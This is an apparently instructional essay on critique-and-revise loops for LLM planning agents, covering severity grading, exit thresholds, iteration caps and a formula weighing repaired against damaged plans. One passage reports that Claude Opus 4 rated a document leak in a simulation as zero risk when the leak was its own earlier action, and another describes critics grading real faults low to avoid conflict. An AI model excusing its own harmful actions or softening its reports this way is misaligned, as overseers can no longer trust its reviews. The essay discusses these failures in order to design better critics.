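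An overall numeric score can be combined with separate limits on individual problems. OpenHands, a coding agent, has an experimental critic that estimates the probability that finished work is successful (the overall score) and the probability of specific problems. The agent has to rework the task if the overall score is below 60% or any single problem has a probability above 75%. In one example, an 82% probability of insufficient testing triggers rework even though the overall score is 70%.

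These percentages measure confidence, not severity. The 82% means that the testing is probably insufficient, but it doesn't measure how much harm this would do. A critic can be certain about a trivial fault or unsure about a disastrous one, so a plan critic could reasonably report both a severity label and a confidence score.

Numeric scores make it easier to adjust a threshold gradually, but they can look more precise than they are. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models score each answer from 0 to 100 three times. It evaluates the stability of the scores separately from their agreement with human ratings, because a model can give the same wrong score every time.

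One weakness of the worst-fault rule is that ten MINOR faults pass as easily as one. Small faults sometimes combine to produce a wrong result, in which case the critic can report the combination as one MAJOR fault, as long as it names that result.

### Why critics grade too high

A critic can justify a high severity grade with one plausible story about what might go wrong, but to justify a low grade it has to rule out every such story, and the text rarely contains enough information for that. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument about reports of security flaws, where inflated grades are easy to see.

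Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rated 240 reports of software flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The software's vendor and the researcher who found the flaw had already agreed on a rating for each report. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports correctly.

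A close reading of four reports suggested some reasons. The models often treated possible harm as actual harm. For example, one flaw let an attacker overwrite files and, according to the report, then plant a login key. The flaw itself disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidentiality as high. When a report left out a fact, the models tended to score for the worst case.

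A plan critic could do the same with the revenue task. The plan doesn't mention time zones, so the critic might reason that an order placed near midnight could be counted in the wrong month, and grade the omission MAJOR. But if the orders table stores dates without times, a missing time-zone conversion isn't a fault in this plan. The critic should have to show that the data contains times before it grades the omission MAJOR.

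Feng and colleagues similarly tried separating evidence from speculation in four reports. One described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 when a restructured report separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims. Neither score is clearly better, because published ratings of this flaw include 3.5 and 8.1.

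Models also inflate the severity of translation errors. In the data used in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026), human annotators marked roughly one major error for every four minor ones. GPT-4o marked about two major errors for every three minor ones, and GPT-4 Turbo marked more major errors than minor ones. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate severity from 1 to 5 and counted only 4 and 5 as major. The number of major errors fell from 1,256 to about 360 in a similar number of text segments. The new prompt also explained the error types and included examples, so the scale may not account for the entire drop.

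A small model may not grade faults well even with clear definitions. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B four grades defined by consequence, from crashes and data loss down to typos. Without further training, both models matched the recorded grades of bug reports less well than simple classifiers based on word frequencies. But the recorded grades are unreliable. Kanatov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of duplicate bug reports, which describe the same problem, have different severities.

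### Why critics grade too low

A critic biased toward agreeing with the planner can find a real fault but grade it too low to matter. GSD's *gsd-plan-checker* lists this among common failures: "Issuing warnings for what are actually blockers to avoid conflict with the planner."

One of GSD's examples shows how easily this could happen. The user decided that a settings page should display costs calculated from a price table. The plan cited this decision but offered fixed labels as a "v1" and left the calculation for later. GSD always makes this a BLOCKER, because the user would not get what they decided on. An agreeable critic might give it a WARNING because it sounds like a sensible first version.

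The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in same-conversation reviews could be extreme. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

Even in a new session, a reviewer can describe a fault and still accept the work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a web framework. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 had named the defect that made it wrong. In those cases the reviewer had found the fault and decided that it didn't matter, so a better search would not have helped. Some of these decisions may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the test that the patch failed may have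 demanded more than the user's request did.

It might help to have the critic write down a fault's consequence before choosing a grade, without knowing which grades pass. A program can then apply the threshold. The written consequence also makes it possible to spot a grade that doesn't fit. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports similar mismatches, in which the reviewer's explanation contradicted its verdict or was too vague to support it. On one benchmark, asking for a repair as well as an explanation raised the number of such explanations from 4 to 16 for Llama 3.1 and from 2 to 18 for Mistral Small 3.1. The effect varied between models, but with a small critic it may be worth asking for the fix in a separate call.

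GSD tells its critic to assume that every plan is flawed until the evidence proves otherwise. This should make the critic less agreeable, but it will probably also cause more false alarms.

### How much grades vary

A model's repeated reviews agree more often on whether a fault exists than on how severe it is. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o check 30 websites against ten usability principles in three separate sessions. On average, two sessions agreed 84% of the time on whether there was a problem and 56% of the time on its exact severity from 0 to 4. Some of this gap is inevitable because five options leave more room for disagreement than two, and many of the differences in severity ratings were small.

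A small difference between two reviews' severity grades changes the outcome only if it crosses the exit threshold. If one review calls a fault MINOR and the next calls it MAJOR, the same plan passes once and fails once. If the grades are MAJOR and CRITICAL, the plan fails both times.

Models newer than GPT-4o can also be inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MTBench, a benchmark of chat responses, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

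Minor faults are especially hard to agree on. Almaghout and colleagues compared error annotations by people and by four models, using F1 to measure how well the marked errors and severities matched. F1 between two people was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Between a model and a person, it was 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors and 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones. A loop that sends plans back for MINOR faults would therefore rely on the findings least likely to be reproducible.

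Severe faults may also be easier to find. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. GPT-5.2, which critiqued and revised its own review, found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. GPT-5 mini showed a similar gap, but two smaller open models did not.

### What one round does to a set of plans

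A stricter exit threshold sends more plans back to the planner. Some of these are flawed, and the revision may repair them. Others are correct, and the revision may damage them. Five shares determine the effect of one round:

- *p* is the share of plans that are correct before the round;
- *s* is the share of flawed plans that the critic flags;
- *r* is the share of those flagged flawed plans that the planner repairs;
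- *a* is the share of correct plans that the critic flags, or the false-alarm rate;
- *b* is the share of those falsely flagged plans that the revision damages.

The share of flawed plans is 1 − *p*. The critic flags *s* of them and the planner repairs *r* of those, so the round gains (1 − *p*)*sr*. Among the correct plans, the critic flags *a* and the planner damages *b* of those, so the round loses *pab*. The change in the share of correct plans is therefore:

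```
change = (1 − p)sr − pab
```

Take an invented set of 100 plans, of which 60 are correct. The planner repairs 60% of the flawed plans that come back to it. One gate revises only for MAJOR or CRITICAL faults, and a stricter one also revises for MINOR faults:

| | Revise for MAJOR or worse | Revise for MINOR or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans flagged, out of 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Correct plans flagged, out of 60 | 12 | 33 |
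| Total revisions | 42 | 69 |
| Flawed plans repaired | 18 | 21.6 |
| Correct plans afterwards if *b* = 0.15 | 76.2 | 76.65 |
| Correct plans afterwards if *b* = 0.25 | 75 | 73.35 |

The stricter gate leads to 3.6 more repaired plans but also sends 21 more correct plans through a needless revision. It yields more correct plans overall only if the planner damages fewer than 3.6 of those 21, or about 17%. If the planner damages 15%, the stricter gate adds less than half a correct plan for 27 extra revisions, or 60 revisions per additional correct plan. At 25%, it requires the same extra revisions and leaves fewer correct plans than the looser gate. Repeated rounds can increase both the gains and the losses.

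The calculation treats every plan as either correct or flawed. Removing a MINOR fault from a plan that would have worked anyway therefore adds nothing to the result, and a plan that produces a slightly incomplete report counts the same as one that deletes a database.

#### Measured values and better planners

Shen and colleagues give realistic values for *s* and *a*, though for patches rather than plans. Across three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected between 22% and 55% of the wrong patches and between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. When Claude Haiku 5.5 went from low to medium effort, the number of wrong patches it rejected rose from 12 to 20 out of 55, but the number of correct ones it rejected also rose, from 2 to 7 out of 35.

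Whether that trade is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of the patches were correct to begin with. If 60% are correct and the author repairs 60% of the wrong ones that come back, medium effort does better unless revisions damage more than about 41% of the falsely rejected patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 83% of the Django patches that pass the usual tests are correct. With that share, the limit falls to about 12%. These limits are rough because the study included only 35 correct patches, but it is clear from the formula that the limit falls as the share of correct patches rises.

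A better planner can therefore make a critic harmful. If 95 of the 100 invented plans were correct and the critic and reviser performed as before, the more lenient gate would repair 2.25 plans and, with *b* at 0.25, damage 4.75. More plans would be correct without any review, so a team that upgrades its planning model should recheck the exit threshold.

#### Choosing a threshold

Revising only for MAJOR faults or worse is a sensible default for a model critic. The rule can be stricter for faults found by a program, because a missing column or a circular dependency is almost never a false alarm. An arbitrary size limit is an exception, since a plan one step over the limit may still work well.

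The damage rate *b* is the hardest value to estimate, because nobody normally checks what a revision did to a plan that was already correct. A team can measure it by giving the planner plans that have led to correct results, along with typical false alarms from the critic, and testing the revised versions.

In the example with *b* at 0.25, the stricter gate leaves more flawed plans than the lenient one, so it would be the more dangerous choice when mistakes have serious consequences. A safer option is to send plans with only MINOR faults to a person instead of back to the planner, so that a false alarm doesn't automatically lead to a revision. In the example, that person would have 27 more plans to read, 21 of them correct.

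## Exit conditions and iteration caps

The exit threshold ends a loop only if the critic eventually rates the plan good enough, and some critics never do. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, had a small model write, criticize and rewrite answers to questions that draw on several documents. When the critic's approval was the only way to finish early, every run on the 60 test questions reached the six-round cap. A loop therefore needs other exits, and it should record which one it took, because some exits are much better evidence than others that the plan is good.

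### What each exit shows

| Exit | What it shows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst severity is at or below the threshold | This critic found no serious fault in this review | Accept the plan |
| No new findings | The critic is repeating objections that the planner has already answered | Let a person or a program settle them |
| Number of faults does not fall | The last revision did not shorten the list, though the plan may still be better | Change the approach or ask the user |
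| A version repeats or alternates | The planner and critic are going in circles | Choose between the saved versions |
| Budget spent | Nothing about the plan | Treat the plan as unfinished |
| Cap reached | The plan has used up its revisions without passing | Ask, stop, choose a version or record the faults |

Only an exit at the threshold is evidence in the plan's favour, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the critic is. If a critic can't detect that "net revenue" excludes refunds, it won't flag a problem in the first revenue draft, however many times it runs.

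A program can detect repeated findings by matching their check and location, since the wording will vary. If the critic repeats its finding that the revenue plan should join before it sums, after the planner has explained that both orders give the same totals, a third round would probably produce the same exchange.

Counting faults is easy but ignores their severity. A revision that turns two MAJOR faults into two MINOR ones has made progress, but the count stays at two. Crucible's *quality gate*, part of a set of instructions for coding agents, compares a weighted score instead. If the score stays the same or rises, Crucible shows the user the findings from both rounds. It sends concerns about the architecture to the user without another round.

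#### Versions that stop changing

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that models repeatedly refining scientific abstracts made most of their edits in the first few rounds. Stopping only when two consecutive versions are identical is too strict, because a model may keep adjusting punctuation in an otherwise stable text. The paper suggests stopping once the changes stay small for several rounds in a row.

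Shrivastava tested a similar rule, which converts each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and stops after two rounds with hardly any change. Stopping this way used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, so revising brought little benefit that stopping early could lose.

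Similarity between versions is a risky exit test for plans. Adding "remove refunded orders" to a long plan changes only one line but alters every figure in the final table, so a program should compare the phases, dependencies and columns instead of the wording. Two versions can also match because both have the same gap. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes this problem and replaces its similarity test with a critique that must identify exactly three flaws. This prevents empty critiques but forces the critic to invent flaws when a plan has fewer than three.

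To catch a plan that switches back and forth between two orders of the same phases, a critique loop has to compare each new version with all the earlier ones, not just the last. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates test questions and saves every intermediate version so that a run can resume after a failure. A critique loop could use saved versions in the same way to recognize a repeat or return to a better version.

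#### Putting the exits in order

Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, lets a plan include a spending cap, such as $10, and stops the run when spending exceeds it. In a critique loop, the money could run out just after a revision, leaving a plan that no critic has read. The loop should start a revision only if the remaining budget covers both the revision and the critique that follows.

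With these exits added, the loop could look like this:

```
gate(draft, critic, reviser):
    saved = []
    for revisions_made in 0, 1, 2, 3:
        review = critic(draft)
        add (draft, review) to saved
        if review has a CRITICAL fault:  return draft, "ask the user"
        if review has no MAJOR fault:    return draft, "accepted"
        if revisions_made is 3:          return best(saved), "cap"
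        if the MAJOR faults are the same as last time:
            return best(saved), "no progress"
        if the budget can't cover a revision and a critique:
            return best(saved), "budget"
        draft = reviser(draft, review)
        if draft matches a saved version:
            return best(saved), "repeat"
```

The function returns the plan and the reason the loop stopped, so the next stage can treat an accepted plan differently from one that ran out of rounds. The loop always ends with a critique, so every revision is checked.

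### How quickly the household critics fell silent

The best figures on how many rounds it takes before a plan critic finds no more problems come from a household-task study by Hariharan and colleagues, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. The study used 100 recorded sessions with 1,408 actions. One model judged each sequence for problems and the same model or another revised it, until the judge found none or five rounds had passed.

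| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences settled so far (%) | 62 | 89 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

A sequence is settled when the judge finds nothing more to change, but it may still contain faults. The study reports recall (the share of faults that the judge flagged) of up to 90% and precision (the share of flags that were right) of up to 100%, but no pair of models achieved both. With DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 90% recall, but a fifth of its flags were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as both judge and planner, with 68% recall. Nearly all the loops had ended by the fifth round, although every pair missed at least a tenth of the faults.

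Judges tended to miss faults that depended on distant steps, such as picking up an object long before anyone needed it. A software plan can have the same kind of fault when a late phase depends on an early one.

The extra rounds helped some models much more than others. When one model did both jobs, Gemini 2.5's recall rose from 74% in a single review to 89% in the loop, and o4-mini's rose from 80% to 88%. Llama 4 Scout gained one point and DeepSeek-R1 none. A team choosing a cap should therefore measure the gain from extra rounds with its own critic, since the average over several models may not apply.

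### From one round to several

The one-round formula can't simply be applied three times, because accepted plans leave the loop. A flawed plan that the critic accepts in the first round gets no second review. The calculation has to follow the plans still in the loop, with *c* for the number of correct ones and *f* for the number of flawed ones:

```
correct plans accepted = (1 − a)c
flawed plans accepted  = (1 − s)f

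after the revision:
new c = a(1 − b)c + srf
new f = abc + s(1 − r)f
```

This example reuses the invented set of 100 plans and the gate that triggers revision only for MAJOR faults or worse. The rates are *p* = 0.6, *s* = 0.75, *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.15.

The first round leaves 76.2 correct plans, as before. The critic has accepted 48 of them, and the other 28.2 (18 repaired and 10.2 undamaged) are among the 42 plans still in the loop. The next two rounds apply the same rates to whatever is left:

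| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans at the start (*c*) | 60 | 28.2 | 11.0 |
| Flawed plans at the start (*f*) | 40 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Correct plans accepted | 48 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| Flawed plans accepted | 10 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Plans sent back | 42 | 16.0 | 5.9 |
| Correct plans in the loop after revision | 28.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| All correct plans if the loop stops here | 76.2 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

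The last row assumes that the system uses the latest version of every plan that hasn't been accepted. After three rounds, the total is 48 + 22.6 + 8.8 + 4.1, or 83.5. Applying the one-round formula three times would give 89.0, because the critic would reconsider plans that had already left the loop.

#### Why false acceptances set the ceiling

With these rates, the share of correct plans never rises above 84.6%, however many rounds the cap allows. At that limit, the critic has accepted every plan, including 15.4 flawed ones per 100, ten of which it accepted in the first round.

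Making the critic better at spotting faults raises this ceiling much more than other improvements do. If the critic flagged 90% of flawed plans instead of 75%, the ceiling would be 93.2%. A planner that repaired every flawed plan it got back would raise it only to 89.2%, and eliminating false alarms would raise it to 85.7%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for systems that keep generating answers until one passes a test. More attempts can't reduce the chance that the test passes a wrong answer. When wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing power is free.

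The invented critic also shows that quick acceptance is weak evidence that plans are sound. It accepts 58% of the plans within one review, 84% within two and 94% within three, which resembles the household results. But almost 16% of the plans accepted within three reviews are flawed.

#### Why real gains are smaller

The calculation assumes that the rates are the same in every round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) makes a similar assumption about how often a model keeps a right answer and corrects a wrong one, and reports that its experiments support it. In a critique loop, however, the plans left after each round are not a random sample, because a flawed plan that comes back a second time is probably hard for the planner to repair.

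In the extreme case, a planner that fails to repair a plan once never repairs it. The share of correct plans would then still be 76.2% after the second round and stay at about 76% after that. If the other rates don't change, the share after three rounds should fall between about 76% and 83.5%.

The critic can also repeat its mistakes. If it raises the same false alarm in every round, it keeps sending back a correct plan, and each revision could damage that plan. If a plan has one fault that the critic detects and another that it misses, the planner may fix the first and get approval for a plan that still fails. Consistency does have one advantage, because a critic that detects a fault will probably keep flagging it until it is fixed.

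### How many rounds to allow

GSD allows three iterations, and the household study allows five. ADP-MA and the Blocksworld studies allow 10 or 15 rounds, and Crucible has a safety limit of 15. Critics like those in the household study would not use most of the rounds after the third.

A high cap doesn't necessarily add many revisions, since accepted plans leave the loop early. In the invented example, the third round revises only six plans and adds 1.9 correct ones, or 0.32 per revision, which is not much less than the 0.39 in the first round. The main reason for a low cap is that the rates may not stay constant, since revising plans that are still rejected after earlier revisions may bring no improvement.

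The evidence on later rounds is mixed. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models whose gains shrank with every round while their costs rose at a roughly constant rate. Stopping according to a threshold worked better than running a fixed number of rounds. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to long loops. On mathematics problems, models with up to eight billion parameters kept correcting wrong answers in later rounds while spoiling few right ones.

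The quality of the revisions matters more than the exact cap. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B solve school mathematics problems and revise every answer five times, regardless of the verifier's verdict. Under favourable conditions, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a stress test with a mismatched prompt, it fell from 70.0% to 11.6%.

In the same stress test, accuracy fell only to 69.0% when the loop stopped revising an answer as soon as a majority of eight verdicts accepted it. An exit for accepted plans therefore protects well against a bad reviser. The researchers' own stopping rule reached 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no revisions.

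Wu and colleagues also derive a rule for when to revise again. Another revision should help if the probability that the plan is already correct is below *r*/(*r* + *b*), with *r* and *b* defined as above. In the example, this limit is 80%. Only 12 of the 42 plans flagged in the first round (29%) are correct, so revising them makes sense. The rule doesn't account for the cost of the revision, and it requires an estimate of *b*, which most teams don't have.

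A cap of three revisions seems a reasonable starting point when the critic is a model that reports all its findings at once. A critic that reports only the earliest fault may need one round for each fault, so its cap should be higher. A higher cap also suits a critic that is a program, because its findings are rarely false alarms.

### GSD's revision loop

Atomic Object's *Getting Shit Done with Get Shit Done* notes that GSD's maintainer abandoned the original repository. The project continues as GSD Core, according to *GSD / Get Shit Done*. GSD Core's instructions describe its revision loop in unusual detail.

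In GSD's *plan phase*, the file that runs the planning workflow, a new planner agent makes each revision, and the checker then reviews the plans again. Under GSD's *Revision Mode*, the planner must act as "Surgeon, not architect" by editing the flagged parts, preserving what works and listing any issue it did not address, with the reason. These instructions should reduce the damage from false alarms, though GSD includes no measurements.

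GSD caps the loop at three iterations, but two of its files count them differently. In *plan phase*, the counter starts at 1 after the first check and the loop stops revising when it reaches 3, which allows three checks and two revisions. In the general *Revision Loop Pattern*, the counter starts at 0 and the loop escalates only when it exceeds 3, which allows four checks and three revisions. The planning workflow lists the general pattern as required reading, so an agent following both has conflicting limits on revisions.

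#### Warnings and issue counts

*gsd-plan-checker* contradicts itself on whether warnings trigger revision, but GSD Core's files show that they do. Both the planning workflow and the general pattern count BLOCKER and WARNING issues together, and the general pattern accepts a plan only if it has no issues worse than INFO.

The general pattern eases this slightly by letting the planner explain why a warning is acceptable instead of fixing it. But unless the checker accepts the explanation, it will probably count the same warning again in the next check, so a harmless disagreement can use up the remaining rounds.

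GSD also compares the number of issues with the number at the previous check. If it hasn't fallen, GSD treats the loop as stalled and prompts the user to decide what to do. Because of how the planning workflow counts, this comparison can detect a stall only at the second check. The first check has nothing to compare with, and the third has already reached the cap.

The general pattern also includes a warning to the planner that the loop will end unless the count falls. This could encourage vaguer plans, which give the checker less to object to. GSD instructs its checker to reject vague tasks, which should help.

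#### Escalation to the user

When the loop stalls, the user can proceed with the current plans or discuss a different approach, which restarts planning and resets the counters. GSD allows two such restarts. If the loop stalls again after that, the user can either proceed or abandon the work.

If the loop reaches its cap instead, GSD lists the remaining issues. The user can proceed with the plans despite these issues, give guidance and try again, or abandon the plans. The instructions set no limit on these retries, so the cap of three limits how long the agents work without supervision, not a plan's total number of revisions.

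### What to do at the cap

A plan that reaches the cap is more likely to be wrong than an accepted one. In the invented example, about six of the 100 plans are still in the loop after the third revision, and 69% of them are correct. Of the plans accepted in the first three rounds, 84% are correct.

One more critique accepts almost four of the six plans and leaves about two, of which 62% are flawed. If a system asks a person about only those two, the interruptions are rare and usually justified.

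#### Ask or stop

Asking the user works best when they can answer the question. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a critic with a fixed number of attempts. When these run out, the system sends an operator or engineer its candidate recommendation, the checks that failed and the minimum additional information it needs. For the revenue task, the question might be how to count partly refunded orders, which further critique could not settle.

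If nobody is available, stopping is safest when a bad plan could do lasting damage. Bernstein's *Spec-quality checklist gate* applies fixed rules to a feature specification before any agent starts to implement it. If any rules still fail after the last automatic fix, the gate stops the process and reports them to the operator. Stopping is easier to justify for fixed rules than for a model's judgment, since a critic prone to false alarms would block many sound plans.

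#### Take the best version

The latest version isn't always the best. Shrivastava found that choosing the highest-scoring round for each answer, instead of always using the sixth, raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is probably too high, because Shrivastava used the same noisy scores to choose the round and to measure the result. A real system would also have to score the answer in every round.

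Wu and colleagues tested a cautious rule that keeps the current answer unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight verdicts. With a verifier that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, the rule kept accuracy at 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without revisions. Choosing the answer with the most verdicts, without requiring a margin, did 45 points worse. Under favourable conditions, the cautious rule was less accurate than revising every answer five times, at 81.0% compared with 87.5%.

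A critique loop that grades faults by severity can choose the version whose worst fault is mildest. If versions tie, it can choose the one with the fewest MAJOR faults, and if they still tie, it can keep the earlier one. Similarly, when a user's own script refines a plan, GSD saves a copy first and restores it if the refined plan fails the checker.

#### Proceed and record the faults

When mistakes are easy to undo, the system can proceed and pass the unresolved findings along with the plan. The household loop returned its last revision even if the judge still objected. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but a coding agent should also receive the objections so that it can watch and test for those problems.

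GSD does this in one case. After the revision loop, a program checks that the plans cover all the user's recorded decisions. If some are missing and the user proceeds anyway, GSD records the override so that a later check can raise it again. GSD has no instruction to record findings that a user overrides when the loop reaches its cap, although that record would be just as useful later.

### Caps at two levels

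A cap that looks modest for one loop can allow a great many calls in a system with two levels. Suppose each round consists of one critique and one revision. A loop with a cap of three then takes at most seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each round. A plan with three phases needs one loop for the plan and three for the expansions:

| Maximum number of model calls | Cap of 3 | Cap of 10 |
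|---|---|---|
| One loop | 7 | 21 |
| Plan loop, then three expansion loops | 28 | 84 |
| The same, starting again from the plan twice | 84 | 252 |
| All phases expanded in every round of the plan loop | 91 | 714 |

If the expansion loops start only after the plan has passed, their calls are added to those of the plan loop. If the system goes back to the plan, the calls multiply, because a new plan needs new expansions. The last row shows the worst case with a cap of three. Each round of the plan loop includes three expansion loops, a plan critique and a plan revision, for a total of 23 calls. Three rounds take 69 calls, and the first draft and the expansion of the final plan bring the total to 91.

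Most jobs would stay far below these limits. With the rates from the invented example, a loop with a cap of three takes 3.2 calls on average, so the four loops take about 13 calls if expansions behave like plans. The high totals matter for the few jobs that go wrong, in which the system may keep restarting without anyone noticing.

GSD also has an optional outer loop, *plan-review-convergence*, in which models from outside the main session review the plans and replanning continues until no HIGH concerns remain or three cycles have passed. GSD describes these reviewers as a replacement for its internal checker. If both were active, each outer cycle could include six agent runs for planning, checking and revising before the outside review began.

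GSD's *Gates Taxonomy* recommends fewer retries for more expensive operations. By that rule, the plan loop should have the lower cap if each of its rounds triggers new expansions. A single limit on model calls for the whole job is also useful, provided a restart doesn't reset it.

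## When the gate passes a flawed plan or damages a good one

Extra rounds of critique cost model calls, and they can also cost correct answers. Khurana ran ADP-MA on 100 database queries with and without critique, using a DeepSeek model throughout, and the system did better without it:

| Code retries allowed | With critique | Without critique |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% correct, 357 seconds | 68% correct, 133 seconds |
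| 1 | 59% correct, 43 seconds | not tested |
| 0 | 59% correct, 50 seconds | 64% correct, 25 seconds |

Khurana blames over-correction, in which revising a correct plan in response to a critique makes it flawed. The critic raised edge cases, such as a filter that might return no rows, and the planner added safeguards that broke working plans. The largest losses were on queries that compare values (four tasks) and queries that rank them (three tasks), where a small change to a filter can change the answer.

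For example, suppose a user of the revenue data asks which region had the lowest revenue in March. The plan is to keep the March orders, add them up by region and return the smallest total. The critic returns the question "What happens if a region has no orders that month?", so the planner gives every region in the customers table a starting total of zero. The plan now returns a region that the company left two years ago, because that region is still in the table and its total is zero.

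Khurana's explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many plans the critique changed, or show a plan before and after a harmful rewrite.

### How firm the seven points are

The simplest check treats the two runs with three retries as separate samples of 100 queries. The standard error of the difference is then:

```
sqrt(0.61 × 0.39 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) = 0.067
```

This gives a 95% interval from about −6 to +20 points, so the true difference could be zero.

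That calculation is too cautious, because both versions answered the same 100 queries, so neither had an easier set. Results still vary by chance from run to run, and Khurana measured this by running the full system three times with the same settings. It passed 60, 60 and 64 queries, and 22 queries passed in some runs but not others. Each of those 22 came out differently in two of the three pairs of runs, so two runs with the same settings disagree on about 15 queries on average. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √15, or nearly four queries. A gap of seven or more would then occur by chance about one time in ten.

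Without code retries, the system also did better without critique, with 64 correct answers against 59. Over both comparisons, the versions without critique answered 12 more queries correctly in 200 attempts. If all the runs are equally noisy, luck would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Critique therefore probably did some harm on these 100 queries, but seven points is a rough estimate of how much.

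Khurana also misreports one result. In the discussion, Khurana writes that removing both critique and code retries lowers the score by 3 points, but the results show that it raises the score from 61% to 64%.

The running times are even less certain. Khurana elsewhere reports averages of 70 and 18.6 seconds for the same model on the same benchmark, far below the 357 seconds in this experiment. The version with critique and one code retry took only 43 seconds, so the critique calls can't account for most of the 224 seconds saved by removing them.

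### Whether harder tasks would be different

Khurana proposes skipping critique on simple queries and keeping it for complex tasks with several phases, where it is supposed to add value. That may be right, but the paper doesn't compare results with and without critique on complex tasks. Its evidence on such tasks concerns other parts of the system. For example, ADP-MA's code worked 65% of the time on the first attempt and 95% of the time after three retries, which is good evidence that retries help but doesn't show whether critique does.

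Each query in the experiment used one small table of 10 to 50 rows. Khurana also turned off both critics together, so the plan critic, the expansion critic or both could have caused the loss.

On harder work, a more thorough plan can produce worse results. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent that fixes real software issues. The agent's standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers added a phase that runs the project's existing tests before anything else, which a plan critic might well recommend. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues with this phase, probably because the long test output distracted the model from finding the bug.

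Removing phases also did harm. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan hurts more than no plan. ADP-MA's critic tells the planner to drop needless phases, so it could do the same damage if it misjudges which ones are needed. The researchers edited these plans themselves, though, so the study shows how sensitive agents are to such changes, not how often a critic would ask for them.

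Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model reject more correct code, but a more detailed prompt made Gemini a better critic in Blocksworld. In *Refining Over Resampling*, adding an explicit critique stage improved the revised answers in most settings, especially for weaker models.

#### Recognizing a simple task

GitHub's Copilot skips review for small changes, but a planning system has to recognize a simple task before it has done the work. The number of phases in the plan is a poor guide to whether the task is simple. In the Roman cities task, ADP-MA's first plan had only one phase because the planner had missed half the problem, so a rule exempting one-phase plans would have skipped the review it needed.

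The inputs are probably a better guide to whether a plan needs critique. The loop could skip critique for a question about one small table and apply it to any task that combines two datasets, even if the plan is short. Very little evidence supports this rule, so it needs testing too.

### The Roman plan that passed

ADP-MA's critic reviewed the one-phase Roman plan and graded it MINOR, which is good enough to pass. An agent then tried to write code for the filter and revised it 11 times without success. The grade rose to MAJOR only after these failures, and the system replaced the plan. The new two-phase plan matched the cities by location first and needed only two more code revisions. The whole job took 21 model calls and nearly 13 minutes.

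The critic could have rejected the plan at the start, because the question was enough to show that a phase was missing. The code's failure showed that something was wrong but added no information about the task.

Khurana also doesn't explain why the system allowed 11 revisions. By default, an agent gets three code retries, and the Monitor treats four revisions as critical.

### Backtracking to the phase, then to the plan

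Backtracking means returning to an earlier stage after execution fails. ADP-MA first assumes that the expansion is at fault, and suspects the plan only if a new expansion doesn't help:

```
when a step still fails after its code retries:
    if this phase has failed fewer than 2 times:
        discard the output of the failed steps
        restore the data as the previous phase left it
        expand the phase again, with other agents or hints
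    else:
        restore the state after data profiling
        write a new plan, using the log of failures
```

The system keeps the data profile because a new plan doesn't change the data. The failure log helps the planner avoid repeating the same approach. A job can also go straight back to planning because of the Monitor's findings, and retry limits prevent endless loops.

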